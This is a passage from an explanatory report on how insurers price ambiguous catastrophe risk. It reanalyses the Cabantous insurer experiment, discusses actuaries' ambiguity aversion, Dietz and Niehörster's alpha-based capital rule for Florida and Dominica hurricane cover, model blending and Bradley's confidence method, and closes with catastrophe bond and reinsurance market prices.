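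The change of benchmark also affects the statistical tests. Cabantous and colleagues compared the logarithms of the premiums, and their F statistics imply a standard error of about 6% for each difference. The 4% load for conflict is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Correcting the check in dollars

Cabantous and colleagues ran a second analysis to allow for insurers who might average arithmetically. They subtracted the expected loss from each quote and compared the amounts left over. The accepted manuscript gives the arithmetic expected loss for the ambiguous versions as $1,125. It should be $1,250, and a footnote in both the manuscript and the published article correctly gives the mean probability as 1.25%.

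The manuscript's table also contains the error. For example, the median quote for fire with a range was $1,500, and the table lists the amount left over as $375. Every such amount in the ambiguous versions is therefore $125 too high, provided the researchers calculated the means in the same way as the medians. The table below gives recalculated amounts for one-year contracts.

| Premium above expected loss | Mean: known | Mean: range | Mean: conflict | Median: known | Median: range | Median: conflict |
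|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $672 | $691 | $527 | $0 | $250 | $250 |
| Flood | $654 | $1,018 | $834 | $100 | $250 | $750 |
| Hurricane | $578 | $882 | $1,094 | $100 | $0 | $675 |
| All hazards | $632 | $857 | $823 | $0 | $250 | $675 |

Across all hazards, the mean amount above expected loss is $225 higher when experts agree on a range than when the probability is known, and $191 higher when experts conflict. Judging from the published tests, both differences are slightly more than twice their standard errors, so they would probably remain significant. The corresponding differences for 20-year contracts, $369 and $275, probably would not. These calculations are approximate because the original analysis also adjusted for differences between participants.

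Even the one-year result depends on insurers adding a fixed dollar amount to the expected loss. If they add a percentage instead, the mean quote of $1,632 for the known risk would be equivalent to $2,040 at 1.25%. The mean quotes in the ambiguous versions were only $67 and $33 higher than that.

The medians are the best evidence for a load. The median participant charged exactly the expected loss when the probability was known, so the choice between a fixed amount and a percentage makes no difference. After the correction, the median load is 20% of the expected loss when experts agree on a range and 54% when they conflict. The median quote under conflict was $1,925, close to the $2,000 that an insurer would charge if it believed only the more pessimistic firm. For hurricanes with a range, however, the median quote was $1,250, which is what an insurer would charge if it used the arithmetic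 average and added no load.

Some insurers probably charged for ambiguity, but the experiment cannot establish a typical load of 25% to 30%. After correction, the load ranges from roughly nothing to half the expected loss, depending on whether one uses the geometric mean or the median. The researchers could have narrowed this range by asking participants what average probability they had used, or by including a known risk of 1.25%.

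### Does conflict cost more than a range?

Michael Smithson proposed in 1999 that people dislike conflicting experts more than experts who agree on something vague, because they find the conflicting experts less trustworthy. Gajdos and Vergnaud, in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, note that his experiments with students supported this, though they used verbal statements instead of probabilities. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 members of the French Institute of Actuaries. They charged significantly more when the probability was ambiguous, and more when experts conflicted than when they agreed on an imprecise estimate.

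The American experiment did not clearly replicate the second result. Premiums were 4.5% higher for conflict than for a range, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.45). Conflict also raised premiums for flood (by 8.5%) and hurricane (by 13.9%), but neither difference was significant. For fire, premiums for conflict were 8% lower on a one-year contract and 29% lower on a 20-year contract, and both differences were significant at the 5% level (p = 0.049 and 0.013). This is weak evidence for a reversal, because the researchers made six such comparisons and one of the two significant results only just met the threshold.

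Insurers may charge more when experts conflict even if they do not dislike conflict. Suppose one firm estimates the probability of a loss at 0.5% and another at 2%. An insurer that gives them equal weight has an average estimate of 1.25%. If both firms instead agree on a range of 0.5% to 2%, and the insurer spreads its belief evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, its average is 1.08%, so it should charge about 15% more under conflict. Even when the averages are equal, conflict can make an insurer's total losses more variable. Under conflict, the insurer considers only 0.5% and 2% possible. If it instead considers every value in a shared range equally likely, the average is still 1.25%, but the variance of the probability is one third as large.

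For 1,000 homes that burn independently, the standard deviation of the number of claims is about 5.6 when experts agree on an evenly spread range and 8.3 when they conflict. An insurer that adds one standard deviation to its expected loss would charge $1,807 per home for the range and $2,078 for the conflict. This reason for charging more disappears if one storm or flood damages all the homes together. Variability would therefore lead insurers to charge more for conflict than for a range when covering fire, but not when covering hurricanes, which is roughly the opposite of what participants did.

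An insurer that sets its capital by the most pessimistic credible estimate would hold the same amount in all of these cases, because that estimate is 2% whether the firms conflict or agree on the range.

### Blaming the modelling firms

Cabantous and colleagues suspected that the answer lay in how insurers explained the uncertainty. An insurer would infer that the task was hard if two firms agreed on a range, but that at least one had made a mistake if they confidently contradicted each other. An insurer that doubted its advisers might lean towards the higher estimate to protect itself.

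For fire, participants judged the firms much as the researchers had predicted. All 26 people who saw both firms estimate 1% rated them competent, compared with 60% of those who saw conflicting estimates. Most of the remaining 40% chose the midpoint of the scale, which the researchers counted as neutral, although the questionnaire labelled it "At least one firm is not competent". The share who agreed that at least one firm had not done its work well was 15% when both firms estimated 1% and 44% when they conflicted. When the firms agreed on a range, 79% rated them competent and 69% called the task highly difficult, compared with 38% who called it highly difficult when the probability was known.

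About two-thirds of participants rated the hurricane modelling firms competent whether the firms agreed on 1% or conflicted, and about a fifth faulted at least one firm in either case. Just over half thought it unusual for two hurricane modellers to agree on a single figure, but only 32% thought it unusual for them to agree on a range. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that these insurers were used to imprecise hurricane estimates. For floods, the share who rated the firms competent fell from 88% to 76% when the firms conflicted, which could also be due to chance.

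Participants' doubts about the firms do not explain the prices. They doubted the firms most over fire, yet charged less when the firms conflicted than when they agreed on a range. For hurricanes, they charged more for conflict, although it hardly affected their opinion of the modellers. Perhaps fire insurers dismissed both firms and relied on their own claims experience. Cabantous and colleagues point out that some modelling firms and insurers had revised their hurricane models after the severe seasons of 2004 and 2005, to allow for a possible climate-related increase in risk. Participants who remembered this may have given the higher hurricane estimate more weight, which would again be a change of belief and not an ambiguity load.

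### Actuaries betting on cards

A more recent experiment with actuaries avoids the benchmark problem, though it does not involve insurance. *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, by Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, compares 84 risk professionals, recruited at an international congress of actuaries in Berlin in 2018, with 125 social science students in Italy. Participants bet on whether a card drawn from a deck would be red or black. The prize for a correct guess was €200 for the actuaries and €20 for the students. The researchers found the sure amount that each person considered as good as the bet.

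Two of the decks matched Ellsberg's urns. One was half red and half black, and the other had 100 red and black cards in unknown proportions. Participants could choose which colour to bet on, so their average chance of winning was 50% with either deck. Yet the actuaries valued the bet on the unknown deck 19% less on average than the bet on the known deck, and the students' average discount was almost the same.

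The researchers also used decks that were either 25% red or 75% red. When participants knew that the two compositions were equally likely, the actuaries discounted the bet by only 2%, not significantly different from zero after a correction for multiple tests. The students discounted it by 14%. When participants weren't told how likely each composition was, the actuaries' discount rose to 11%. The actuaries could evidently combine two models when given the weights, but they still disliked having to choose them.

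Bosetti, in *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else*, concludes that ambiguity aversion is more like a preference than a miscalculation. The experiment supports this for the actuaries, because the usual business reasons for a load did not apply: they were not protecting an employer's capital or competing with better-informed rivals. But they were betting on gains at roughly even odds, so the 19% is weak evidence of how much they would add to the price of a 1% chance of a large loss.

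The card bets also give some indirect evidence about conflict. One deck was either all red or all black, with unstated odds. Actuaries discounted this bet by 12%, less than the 19% for the deck that could contain any mixture. If they disliked sharply opposed possibilities in themselves, they should have discounted the all-or-nothing deck more. Any aversion to conflicting experts may therefore come from distrust of the experts, who had no part in the card bets.

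### Buyers pay more too

Customers also dislike uncertain probabilities, which makes it easier for insurers to charge a load. Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2021) surveyed more than 4,000 Americans for *Uncertainty and the Demand for Insurance*, a preliminary draft. Respondents owned an imaginary machine worth $5 in real money and stated the most they would pay to insure it. The researchers compared each known probability with a range centred on it, such as 5% with 1% to 9%, so the averages matched if respondents considered values above and below the midpoint equally likely. For small probabilities and wide ranges, uncertainty raised the amount people would pay by as much as 100% of the expected loss.

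Half the respondents learned that every probability in the range was equally likely. They paid about as much extra as those who learned only the range, so missing information about the odds cannot fully explain the extra payment. Some may have found the range harder to think about.

When a risk is ambiguous, people may be willing to pay more for insurance but less willing to buy it. In *Insurance demand under ambiguity and conflict for extreme risks*, Dupont-Courtade (2012) surveyed a large representative sample of the French public and treated the decision to insure separately from the price. More than a quarter of respondents refused to buy insurance, and people were more willing to insure when the risk was known. If an insurer adds an ambiguity load, some customers may therefore accept it while others buy no insurance.

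## Hurricane models that disagree

These experiments measured the loads that insurers quoted when experts disagreed in hypothetical cases. Hurricane insurers face such disagreements in practice, and economists have used hurricane models to calculate how large a load an insurer should charge.

Dietz and Niehörster's *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (2020) cites estimates from the three leading commercial modellers that put the insured loss from a 1-in-250-year Florida hurricane between $54 billion and $151 billion. Estimates from a single model are also very uncertain. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Insurers should use multi model approach to reduce catastrophe model uncertainty* (2011), the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter thought that if a model estimated an extreme loss of $1 billion for a nationwide portfolio, the true figure could plausibly lie between $600 million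 and $1.9 billion. For a local portfolio, the range was $250 million to $4.3 billion.

Insurers use the models anyway because relying on past losses turned out worse. Several insurers and reinsurers failed after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, mainly because they had based their prices and reserves on the previous two decades. Intense Atlantic hurricanes averaged 1.5 a year from 1971 to 1991, compared with 2.2 a year over the longer period from 1944.

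### From a survival constraint to a premium

The premium formula near the start of this report, L + y × (Z′ − Z), describes a "safety-first" insurer, an idea J. Stone set out in a 1973 paper on catastrophe insurance. The insurer maximises its expected profit subject to a survival constraint, which caps the chance of losing more than its capital. The European Union's Solvency II rules set that cap at 1 in 200 a year.

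To price a contract, the insurer starts from an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that its losses in a year will exceed any given amount. It must hold capital equal to the loss it has a 0.5% chance of exceeding. It calculates this capital for its existing business (Z) and again with the new contract included (Z′), and the difference, Z′ − Z, is the extra capital. Without the survival constraint, a competitive insurer would charge only the expected loss.

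When models disagree, the insurer has several exceedance curves. Dietz and Walker propose that it set its capital using the highest and lowest of them:

capital = α × (highest 1-in-200 loss) + (1 − α) × (lowest 1-in-200 loss)

The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and represents the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. At α = 1, the insurer holds enough capital to satisfy the constraint even if the most pessimistic model is right, as Dietz and Walker required in their 2012 version.

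Suppose model A gives an expected loss of $2 million and a 1-in-200 loss of $40 million, while model B gives $4 million and $100 million. The insurer trusts the models equally, so its expected loss is $3 million. It has no other business and pays 10% a year for capital. At α = 0.5 the insurer holds $70 million and charges $10 million. At α = 1 it holds $100 million and charges $13 million.

The expected loss is $3 million in both cases, and ambiguity affects only the capital. The insurer wants to maximise its average profit, so it uses an average over the models to calculate the expected loss. It departs from that average only when it considers its own survival. This separates the insurer's beliefs about the models, which determine the expected loss, from its attitude to ambiguity.

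When the models differ only about the average loss, an insurer with α = 1 holds extra capital equal to half the difference between the highest and lowest averages, as in the 2012 version. For other values of α, Dietz and Walker multiply this amount by 2α − 1. If the averages run from $20 million to $60 million and α is 0.75, the extra capital is 0.5 × $20 million, or $10 million.

As with the Computeez warranties, selling more contracts does not reduce the uncertainty per contract. If the same model is the most pessimistic about ten similar contracts, the insurer needs ten times the extra capital it would need for one. But if the order of the models, from most to least pessimistic, is reversed for a contract, that contract hedges the ambiguity in the rest of the book and could justify a discount.

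### Fifteen models of Florida hurricanes

Dietz and Niehörster applied the rule to about five million homes in Florida. They used 15 models of hurricane activity, which combined global climate models with various physical and statistical methods for predicting Atlantic storms. Each model supplied a set of storm frequencies, and a simplified loss model from Risk Management Solutions converted these into an exceedance curve. The researchers weighted the models equally because they had no straightforward way to rank them. They set the cost of capital at 10% and required the insurer to survive a 1-in-200-year loss.

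An insurer would charge $8.8 billion a year if it believed only the most optimistic model, and $16.3 billion if it believed only the most pessimistic, a statistical model based on sea temperatures in the region where Atlantic hurricanes form. If it used all 15 models with α = 0.5, it would charge $11.3 billion, made up of $3.8 billion in expected loss and $7.5 billion for capital. At α = 1, the premium rises to $13.6 billion.

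Even at α = 1, the premium is $2.7 billion below the price under the sea-temperature model alone. The insurer holds about $98 billion of capital in both cases. But at α = 1 it wants to survive if the most pessimistic model is right, without assuming that it is, so it still uses the average expected loss of $3.8 billion. The published figures imply an expected loss of about $6.5 billion under the sea-temperature model.

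The survival constraint affects the premium more than α does. When Dietz and Niehörster required the insurer to survive a 1-in-500-year loss, the premium rose to about $14.7 billion at α = 0.5 and about $17 billion, or 4.5 times the expected loss, at α = 1. The stricter constraint added roughly $3.4 billion, while moving α from 0.5 to 1 under the original constraint added only $2.3 billion.

These premiums are probably too high for a large reinsurer, because the calculation treats the Florida homes as its only business. A reinsurer that also covered Japanese earthquakes would need less additional capital to cover the homes. On the other hand, the 15 models differ only in how they represent storms, and real insurers are also unsure how much damage a given storm would do.

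### Damage to homes in Dominica

The second case reverses this. Dietz and Niehörster priced hurricane cover for 3,000 low-income homes on the Caribbean island of Dominica, using one storm model and six assumptions about how well the homes would withstand the storms. The most pessimistic assumed the homes had no protection, and the others assumed partly reinforced roofs or full retrofits.

The average expected loss was $184,516, or about $62 a home. At α = 0.5, the premium was $934,322, or $311 a home. At α = 1, it was 43% higher, or $444 a home. This was twice the percentage increase in Florida because the losses for unprotected homes were far higher than the rest. At α = 0.5, the premium already exceeded the price under five of the six assumptions.

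An insurer can investigate the condition of 3,000 roofs, unlike the frequency of severe hurricanes. Moving from α = 0.5 to α = 1 costs the homeowners almost $400,000 a year. A survey of the buildings might well cost less, and it would also reduce the disagreement.

### Blending the models

Insurers with several models often blend them into one exceedance curve and then price as if there were no ambiguity. Slides from a Casualty Actuarial Society (2015) seminar report that when a company submitted results from several models, the rating agency A.M. Best normally averaged them equally, but would accept unequal weights if the company could justify them. Florida's insurance regulator, however, did not permit blending, according to slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2014).

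There are two main methods. Frequency blending takes a given loss and averages the models' probabilities of exceeding it. Severity blending takes a given probability and averages the losses that the models associate with it. The expected loss is the same under both, but the capital usually differs. Suppose models A and B from the earlier example have these exceedance curves:

| Annual loss above | Model A | Model B | Average |
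|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 0.50% | 0.80% | 0.65% |
| $60 million | 0.30% | 0.70% | 0.50% |
| $70 million | 0.25% | 0.65% | 0.45% |
| $100 million | 0.15% | 0.50% | 0.325% |

For frequency blending, the insurer finds 0.5% in the last column, which corresponds to a 1-in-200 loss of $60 million. For severity blending, it averages the two models' 1-in-200 losses, $40 million and $100 million, to get $70 million. The premiums are $9 million and $10 million, respectively.

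Frequency blending applies arithmetic pooling at every size of loss. Insurers can also do it with simulated years. In an example from *Will it Blend?* (Risk Management Solutions, 2013), a user has 10,000 simulated years from each of two models and wants a 70/30 blend, so the user draws 7,000 years at random from the first model and 3,000 from the second. This keeps the individual storms intact, so the insurer can still see how one storm would affect different parts of its business, which it can't do after severity blending.

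Severity blending is the same as geometric pooling when the models differ only in how often storms occur and the probability of exceeding a loss falls exponentially as the loss grows. In this case, frequency blending requires at least as much capital as severity blending, because an arithmetic average is never below a geometric one.

In the table, frequency blending requires less capital because model B's probabilities decline slowly between $70 million and $100 million. If model B instead gave a 0.8% chance of a loss above $85 million, and model A gave 0.2%, the average would be 0.5% and frequency blending would require $85 million of capital. Both models would still have the same 1-in-200 losses. An insurer therefore cannot tell which method is more cautious without looking at the rest of the curves.

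### Does blending ignore ambiguity or favour it?

Dietz and Niehörster found that frequency blending and severity blending both gave lower premiums than α = 0.5 in Florida and Dominica. To reach the premium at α = 0.5, an insurer would have to multiply a frequency-blended premium by at least 1.15 in Florida and 1.3 in Dominica. For severity blending, the multipliers were 1.08 and 1.09. The blended premiums below are approximate because they are calculated from these multipliers.

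| Basis of premium | Florida | Dominica |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $3.8 billion | $184,516 |
| Frequency blending | $9.8 billion | $719,000 |
| Severity blending | $10.5 billion | $857,000 |
| α = 0.5 | $11.3 billion | $934,322 |
| α = 1 | $13.6 billion | $1,332,091 |

In a 2019 working paper, Dietz and Niehoerster concluded that blending could lead an insurer to price as if it sought ambiguity. An insurer does this when its α is below 0.5, because it then gives more weight to the optimistic extreme than to the pessimistic one. In the two-model example, frequency blending gives $60 million of capital, which corresponds to an α of one third. In the published article, they write more cautiously that blending can imply relatively low aversion to ambiguity, and possibly ambiguity seeking.

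The gap in Florida has two causes. Blending gives the sea-temperature model one fifteenth of the weight, but at α = 0.5 that model gets half the weight in the capital calculation. When Dietz and Niehörster removed it, the premium at α = 0.5 fell to $10.07 billion, slightly below the severity-blended premium of $10.11 billion. The frequency-blended premium was still lower, at $9.3 billion, because the Florida curves were shaped like those of models A and B.

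Whether a blended premium favours ambiguity depends on what counts as neutral. Dietz and Niehörster acknowledge that an α of 0.5 is neutral only if the models are arranged symmetrically around a central one. The Florida and Dominica models are not, since each set has an extremely pessimistic model but no equally optimistic one. Dietz and Walker describe an insurer that averages the probabilities across models, as frequency blending does, and sets its capital from the result. This insurer is neutral towards ambiguity because it treats disagreement between models like any other risk.

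On this view, a frequency-blended premium contains no ambiguity load, positive or negative. The multipliers of 1.15 and 1.3 then measure the load that an insurer charges at α = 0.5. In Florida that load is about $1.5 billion, or 39% of the expected loss. At α = 1 it is about $3.8 billion, as much as the expected loss. In Dominica the load at α = 1 is more than three times the expected loss. An insurer that wants no ambiguity load can charge the frequency-blended premium, provided it believes its weights.

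The weights can change the result considerably. Dietz and Niehörster varied the weight on the assumption that the Dominican homes had no protection, and split the rest equally among the other five. Severity blending gave a higher premium than α = 0.5 once this weight passed 28%, but frequency blending did so only above 69%.

The 69% figure also helps to show which version of the rule the calculations used. Dietz and Niehörster describe the rule in words as a weighted average of the highest and lowest losses, as above, but the formula printed in both papers averages the highest and lowest probabilities of exceeding a given amount. Under the printed formula, frequency blending would match α = 0.5 in Dominica with no more than half the weight on the most pessimistic assumption, because the other five assumptions give probabilities at least as high as the lowest. The reported threshold is higher,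 so the calculations evidently averaged losses. An insurer using the rule has to choose a version, and for models A and B, α = 0.5 requires $70 million if it averages losses and $60 million if it averages probabilities.

### Choosing α

The theory does not determine α. Dietz and Niehörster found no direct evidence of the values insurers use, and the surveys of actuaries and underwriters don't supply any because they included no questions about capital. Dietz and Niehörster suggest that an insurer calculate its premiums at several values and consider which it finds reasonable. They give 0.5 to 1 as a plausible range for a company that is fairly averse to ambiguity. In Florida, premiums at the two ends of that range differ by $2.3 billion a year. An insurer that chooses α by looking at the premiums may be using the formula to justify a price it already had in mind.

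The theory behind α was developed for individuals and social planners. Dietz and Walker leave open whether it is rational for a company to follow such a rule. Shareholders who own many companies can spread their risk and may not want each one to hold capital against its most pessimistic model, though a regulator that has to protect policyholders might want this.

Competition may also limit the choice of α. *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which insurers choose α strategically. Brokers bring risks to the market and accept the lowest quote, so an insurer with a high α holds more capital but loses business. The researchers looked for an equilibrium, in which no insurer would gain by changing its α.

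When the insurers were the same size, competition stabilised premiums and the insurers covered more risks. When sizes varied, large insurers gained market power and small ones chose aggressive values of α to compete. A market modelled on Lloyd's of London, where a lead insurer sets the terms and others take shares of the same risk, encouraged more cautious choices and had fewer bankruptcies. These results come from a simulation, but they suggest that an insurer's α partly depends on its rivals and on how the market shares risk. If so, a low α in a competitive market would be poor evidence that the insurer is comfortable with ambiguity.

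Ambiguity can raise prices even without a capital rule. In *Correlation Ambiguity, Diversification Fragility, and Insurance Pricing*, Deng and Pang (2026) model an insurer that knows the distribution of its claims but not how closely they are correlated with its investment returns, so it assumes the least favourable correlation in a range. For a given amount of insurance and risky investment, the cost of this caution is proportional to the width of the range. The insurer can respond by investing less in risky assets or by selling less insurance. If it sells less insurance, the price rises and customers bear part of the cost. Once it has given up either activity entirely, a wider range has no further effect. Dietz and Walker's formula, in which all the load comes from required capital, may therefore omit part of what an insurer would charge.

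### Choosing the models

The α rule also depends heavily on which models the insurer includes. Dietz and Niehörster recalculated the Florida premium 15 times, leaving out a different model each time, and it changed little unless they removed one of the two extremes. The published figures imply that removing the sea-temperature model would lower the premium at α = 1, the greatest possible aversion to ambiguity, to about $11.3 billion. That is the same as the premium with all 15 models at α = 0.5, the supposedly neutral value.

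An insurer can't buy only the two extreme models, because it needs the others to estimate the expected loss. The model with the lowest 1-in-200 loss in Florida had quite a high expected loss, so averaging only the two extremes made the expected loss much too high. Both extreme models are statistical and use the same sea temperatures, but the one with the lowest 1-in-200 loss adds one variable, wind shear (the change in wind with height).

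The rule ignores how credible the extremes are. At α = 1, the sea-temperature model determines the capital even if the insurer thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is right. Dietz and Niehörster mention an alternative, the "smooth ambiguity" model, which weights every model by its credibility and then gives additional weight to bad outcomes. Someone must still decide which models to include. If the true risk is worse than every model in the set estimates, even α = 1 provides too little capital. Dietz and Niehörster would allow an insurer to keep using a rule-of-thumb multiplier to cover that possibility.

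Bradley's main objection is that the rules for decisions under ambiguity take a set of models as given, but the choice of that set largely determines the answer. There may be many candidate models, and he cites a 2007 assessment by a Florida state commission that used an ensemble of 972 hurricane models. If an insurer includes every defensible model, and every reasonable setting of each one, the range of estimates becomes so wide that a cautious rule produces premiums nobody would pay.

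Bradley argues that averaging models makes sense only when they share similar structural assumptions, which hurricane models often do not. There are also many ways to score models against past storms, and an insurer can get almost any reasonable answer by choosing the right scoring method. It could instead exclude models that fall below some standard of reliability or are too far from the best one, but it would then have to justify the cut-off. A cut-off chosen without a reason is as arbitrary as the choice of α.

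### Bradley's confidence levels

Bradley proposes that scientists arrange the candidate probability distributions in nested sets instead of looking for one correct set of models. The smallest set contains only the best-supported distributions, and each larger set adds less well-supported ones. A larger set gives a less precise answer that is more likely to be right. For example, scientists might have low confidence that the probability of a flood is exactly 25%, but medium confidence that it is between 20% and 30%.

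Confidence in this sense differs from probability. Suppose someone estimates the chance of rain tomorrow from how often it usually rains, then consults the latest weather models and gets the same figure. The probability has not changed, but much more evidence now supports it. Bradley, following the economist John Maynard Keynes, calls this support the weight of evidence.

The insurer then decides how much confidence it needs, based on how cautious it is and how much is at stake. It might accept medium confidence for a small contract but require high confidence for one that could bankrupt it. It takes the smallest set of distributions that provides this confidence and holds enough capital to satisfy the survival constraint under every distribution in the set. It then calculates a premium under each distribution and charges the highest.

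In Bradley's example, an insurer is choosing between hurricane cover in Florida and earthquake cover in Pakistan. The best estimates of the losses are the same, but the evidence for the hurricane estimates is much stronger. The figures below are invented to show how the method works. They assume an expected loss of $3 million under every model, capital that costs 10% a year, and an insurer with no other business.

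| Confidence required | Florida: highest 1-in-200 loss | Florida: premium | Pakistan: highest 1-in-200 loss | Pakistan: premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (best estimate only) | $50 million | $8 million | $50 million | $8 million |
| Medium | $65 million | $9.5 million | $80 million | $11 million |
| High | $100 million | $13 million | $150 million | $18 million |

Suppose the market price of each contract is $10 million. An insurer that relies on the best estimates will accept both. One that needs medium confidence will accept the Florida contract and refuse the Pakistan one, and one that needs high confidence will refuse both. Bradley points out that most insurers have to take the market price, so the method would often determine which contracts they sell rather than what they charge.

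The insurer's existing business could reverse the choice. If it already covers many homes in Florida, another Florida contract will add to its losses from the same storms, whereas an earthquake in Pakistan would be independent of them. The Pakistani contract might then require less extra capital, even though its probabilities are more ambiguous.

Bradley's pricing rule is stricter than Dietz and Walker's because it applies caution to the expected loss as well as to the capital. If an insurer needed enough confidence to require including all 15 Florida models, it would charge the highest price under any of them, $16.3 billion. With α = 1, Dietz and Walker's rule gives $13.6 billion. The additional $2.7 billion lets the insurer expect a profit, not just survive, even if the most pessimistic model is right. If the 15 models deserve equal weight, however, the insurer will make far more than it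 needs to on average, and a competitor could undercut it while holding just as much capital.

Unlike a fixed α, the confidence method gives a reason to leave out extreme models when the stakes are low and to include them when the stakes are high. But it is hard to decide how much evidence puts a model in the medium set rather than the high one, and experts who disagree about the probabilities may disagree about this too. Bradley gives no formula for converting the size of a possible loss into a required level of confidence. An insurer could still move an inconvenient model from one set to another, though it would have to defend the move on scientific grounds.

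The method also shows why an insurer might pay a reinsurer to take an ambiguous risk. In another of Bradley's examples, an insurer must consider three exceedance curves and needs about $7 million of additional capital to reduce its chance of ruin from 5% to 0.2%. A reinsurer that is neutral towards ambiguity uses only one of the curves and needs $5 million. If capital costs 10%, the reinsurer can carry this part of the risk for $200,000 a year less, and the two companies can share the saving. Bradley thinks that even reinsurers may be too averse to ambiguity to cover the rarest and most damaging events, and that insuring them may require the public sector to take some of the risk.

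## Market prices for catastrophe and terrorism cover

Bradley's reinsurers and the insurers in the Florida calculations charge whatever their pricing rule gives, but real sellers have to find buyers. The prices they agree for catastrophe cover are often two to nine times the expected loss, a far larger load than the surveys' typical quarter to a half. But a market price also includes a capital load and any extra profit a seller can make when it has few rivals, and it depends on the seller's own beliefs about the probability. Most of the load on natural catastrophes seems to come from these factors rather than from ambiguity. Terrorism prices rose much more sharply after September 2001, but for several reasons at once.

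### What reinsurers and bondholders charge

A catastrophe reinsurance contract usually pays the part of an insurer's losses that falls between two amounts. In 1997 the American insurer USAA arranged cover for 80% of its losses between $1 billion and $1.5 billion from a single catastrophe, a maximum of $400 million. Investors put up this money in advance by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their principal if the disaster happens. A modelling firm estimated the expected annual loss at 0.63% of the cover. *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot 1999) reports that investors received 5.76 percentage points above a standard interest rate, 9.1 times the expected loss. Similar bonds paid 7.7 times the expected loss in 1998 and 8.3 times in 1999.

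In 1996 the California Earthquake Authority, a state fund, was about to raise money through a bond of this kind when National Indemnity, a subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway, offered to reinsure it for less. National Indemnity's price was still 6.3 times the expected loss. On the next trading day Berkshire's market value rose by almost $300 million relative to the wider market. Froot takes this as a sign that shareholders thought the price was well above fair value, although a gain of 0.75% in a day could also be chance.

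These were unusually high multiples. Lane and Mahul (2008), in *Catastrophe Risk Pricing*, collected the issue prices of 247 catastrophe bond tranches sold between 1997 and early 2008. They fitted a line through the prices, with the expected loss taken from the risk analysis that investors received with each bond:

premium = 3.2% + 2.09 × expected loss

With the fitted line forced through zero, the premium was 2.69 times the expected loss. Adjusting for swings in the overall level of reinsurance prices reduced the multiple to 2.33.

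The fixed 3.2% explains why multiples are highest for rare events. With an expected loss of 5%, the formula gives a premium of 13.7%, or 2.7 times the expected loss. With USAA's 0.63%, it gives 4.5%, or 7.2 times the expected loss. This rise would occur if investors simply wanted a minimum reward for each dollar they put at risk, though Zhu (2007) treats it as part of the puzzle of catastrophe bond prices. Ambiguity could also produce the 3.2%, because Hogarth's anchoring formula adds a roughly fixed amount to small probabilities. However, his formula raises the weight by slightly less than one point for each further point of expected loss, while bond investors charged about two more points of premium.

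| Cover | Expected loss | Premium | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| California earthquake reinsurance, 1996 | 1.70% | 10.75% | 6.3 |
| USAA bond, 1997 | 0.63% | 5.76% | 9.1 |
| Swiss Re Arbor bond, 2003 | 4.86% | 15.25% | 3.1 |
| Swiss Re Arbor bond, 2005 | 4.86% | 12.00% | 2.5 |
| Swiss Re Successor bond, 2006 | 5.04% | 17.50% | 3.5 |
| Swiss Re Successor bond, 2007 | 5.04% | 14.00% | 2.8 |

All these multiples depend on the modelled expected loss. Froot notes that revisions to the model cut USAA's estimated losses by 10% to 14% between 1997 and 1999, even though the company was insuring slightly more property. Investors using the old model would have calculated a lower multiple for 1999.

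More recent figures mostly measure price by reinsurers' "rate on line", which is the premium divided by the maximum payout. According to Insurance Business' *Surging catastrophe reinsurance pricing drives US Re proposal*, an index of this rate stood at about 280% of its 1990 level in 2023 and 2024 and has fallen only modestly since. This index doesn't measure how far the multiple of expected loss rose, because the expected loss per dollar of cover may have risen too. Keys and Mulder (2024) come closer by comparing American homes with different levels of disaster risk. In 2017, homes with one standard deviation more risk had annual premiums $220 higher. By 2024 the difference was $615, and neither construction costs nor state-specific factors explained the increase.

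### Scarce capital

In theory, the premium on a catastrophe bond should be close to the expected loss, because investors around the world could each take a small share of the risk and would need little reward for it. Hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the stock market, and even a loss of several billion dollars is small compared with the world's financial wealth. Froot's main explanation for the high premiums is that capital does not flow freely into reinsurance. Raising new capital is expensive for reinsurers, especially after a disaster has used up some of their existing capital. Because they have few competitors, they may also be able to keep prices high.

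Froot and O'Connell (1999), in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, tested this explanation on 489 contracts that the broker Guy Carpenter arranged between 1970 and 1994. They used industry losses since 1949 to estimate how often each type of catastrophe occurred and how much damage it did. They then simulated 1,250 years of catastrophes and calculated each contract's average payout over those years. They measured a contract's price as its premium divided by this average.

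Prices were sometimes below the expected loss in the 1970s and early 1980s. By 1993, the year after Hurricane Andrew, they were between five and seven times their historical average. They may have risen because reinsurers learned from Andrew that hurricanes were more dangerous than they had thought, or because reinsurers were short of capital. If reinsurers had only revised their view of hurricanes, prices for other perils and regions should have stayed much the same. A shortage of capital would raise all prices, because the same capital backs every contract.

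A $10 billion catastrophe in one region raised the price of all reinsurance contracts by about 19% over the next year. On top of this, an insurer with the entire market in that region paid only about 4% more than one with no business there. When Froot and O'Connell sorted contracts by type of catastrophe instead, the general increase was more than 40%, and prices did not rise more for contracts with greater exposure to the type that had occurred. After Hurricane Andrew, prices rose most for the contracts least exposed to hurricanes. Insurers also bought between 5% and 16% less reinsurance, which is consistent with a fall in supply.

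The same thing happened after Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma in 2005. Figures in a presentation by Froot (2007) show that cover for a hurricane causing at least $30 billion of damage cost exactly its expected loss in 2005 and 5.1 times as much in 2006. Cover for a $15 billion earthquake rose from 1.7 to 3.5 times its expected loss, although the storms provided no new information about earthquakes. The larger increase for hurricanes may partly reflect new beliefs about them and partly the amount of hurricane risk reinsurers already held.

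| Explanation | Earthquake cover after a hurricane | The same bond in different years |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce capital | Price rises | Price follows the supply of capital |
| Revised view of hurricanes | Little change | Changes with new evidence |
| Ambiguity aversion | Little change, unless the hurricane discredits all models | Changes if experts disagree more or less |
| Observed | Price roughly doubled, 2005 to 2006 | 2.5 to 3.5 times expected loss, 2003 to 2007 |

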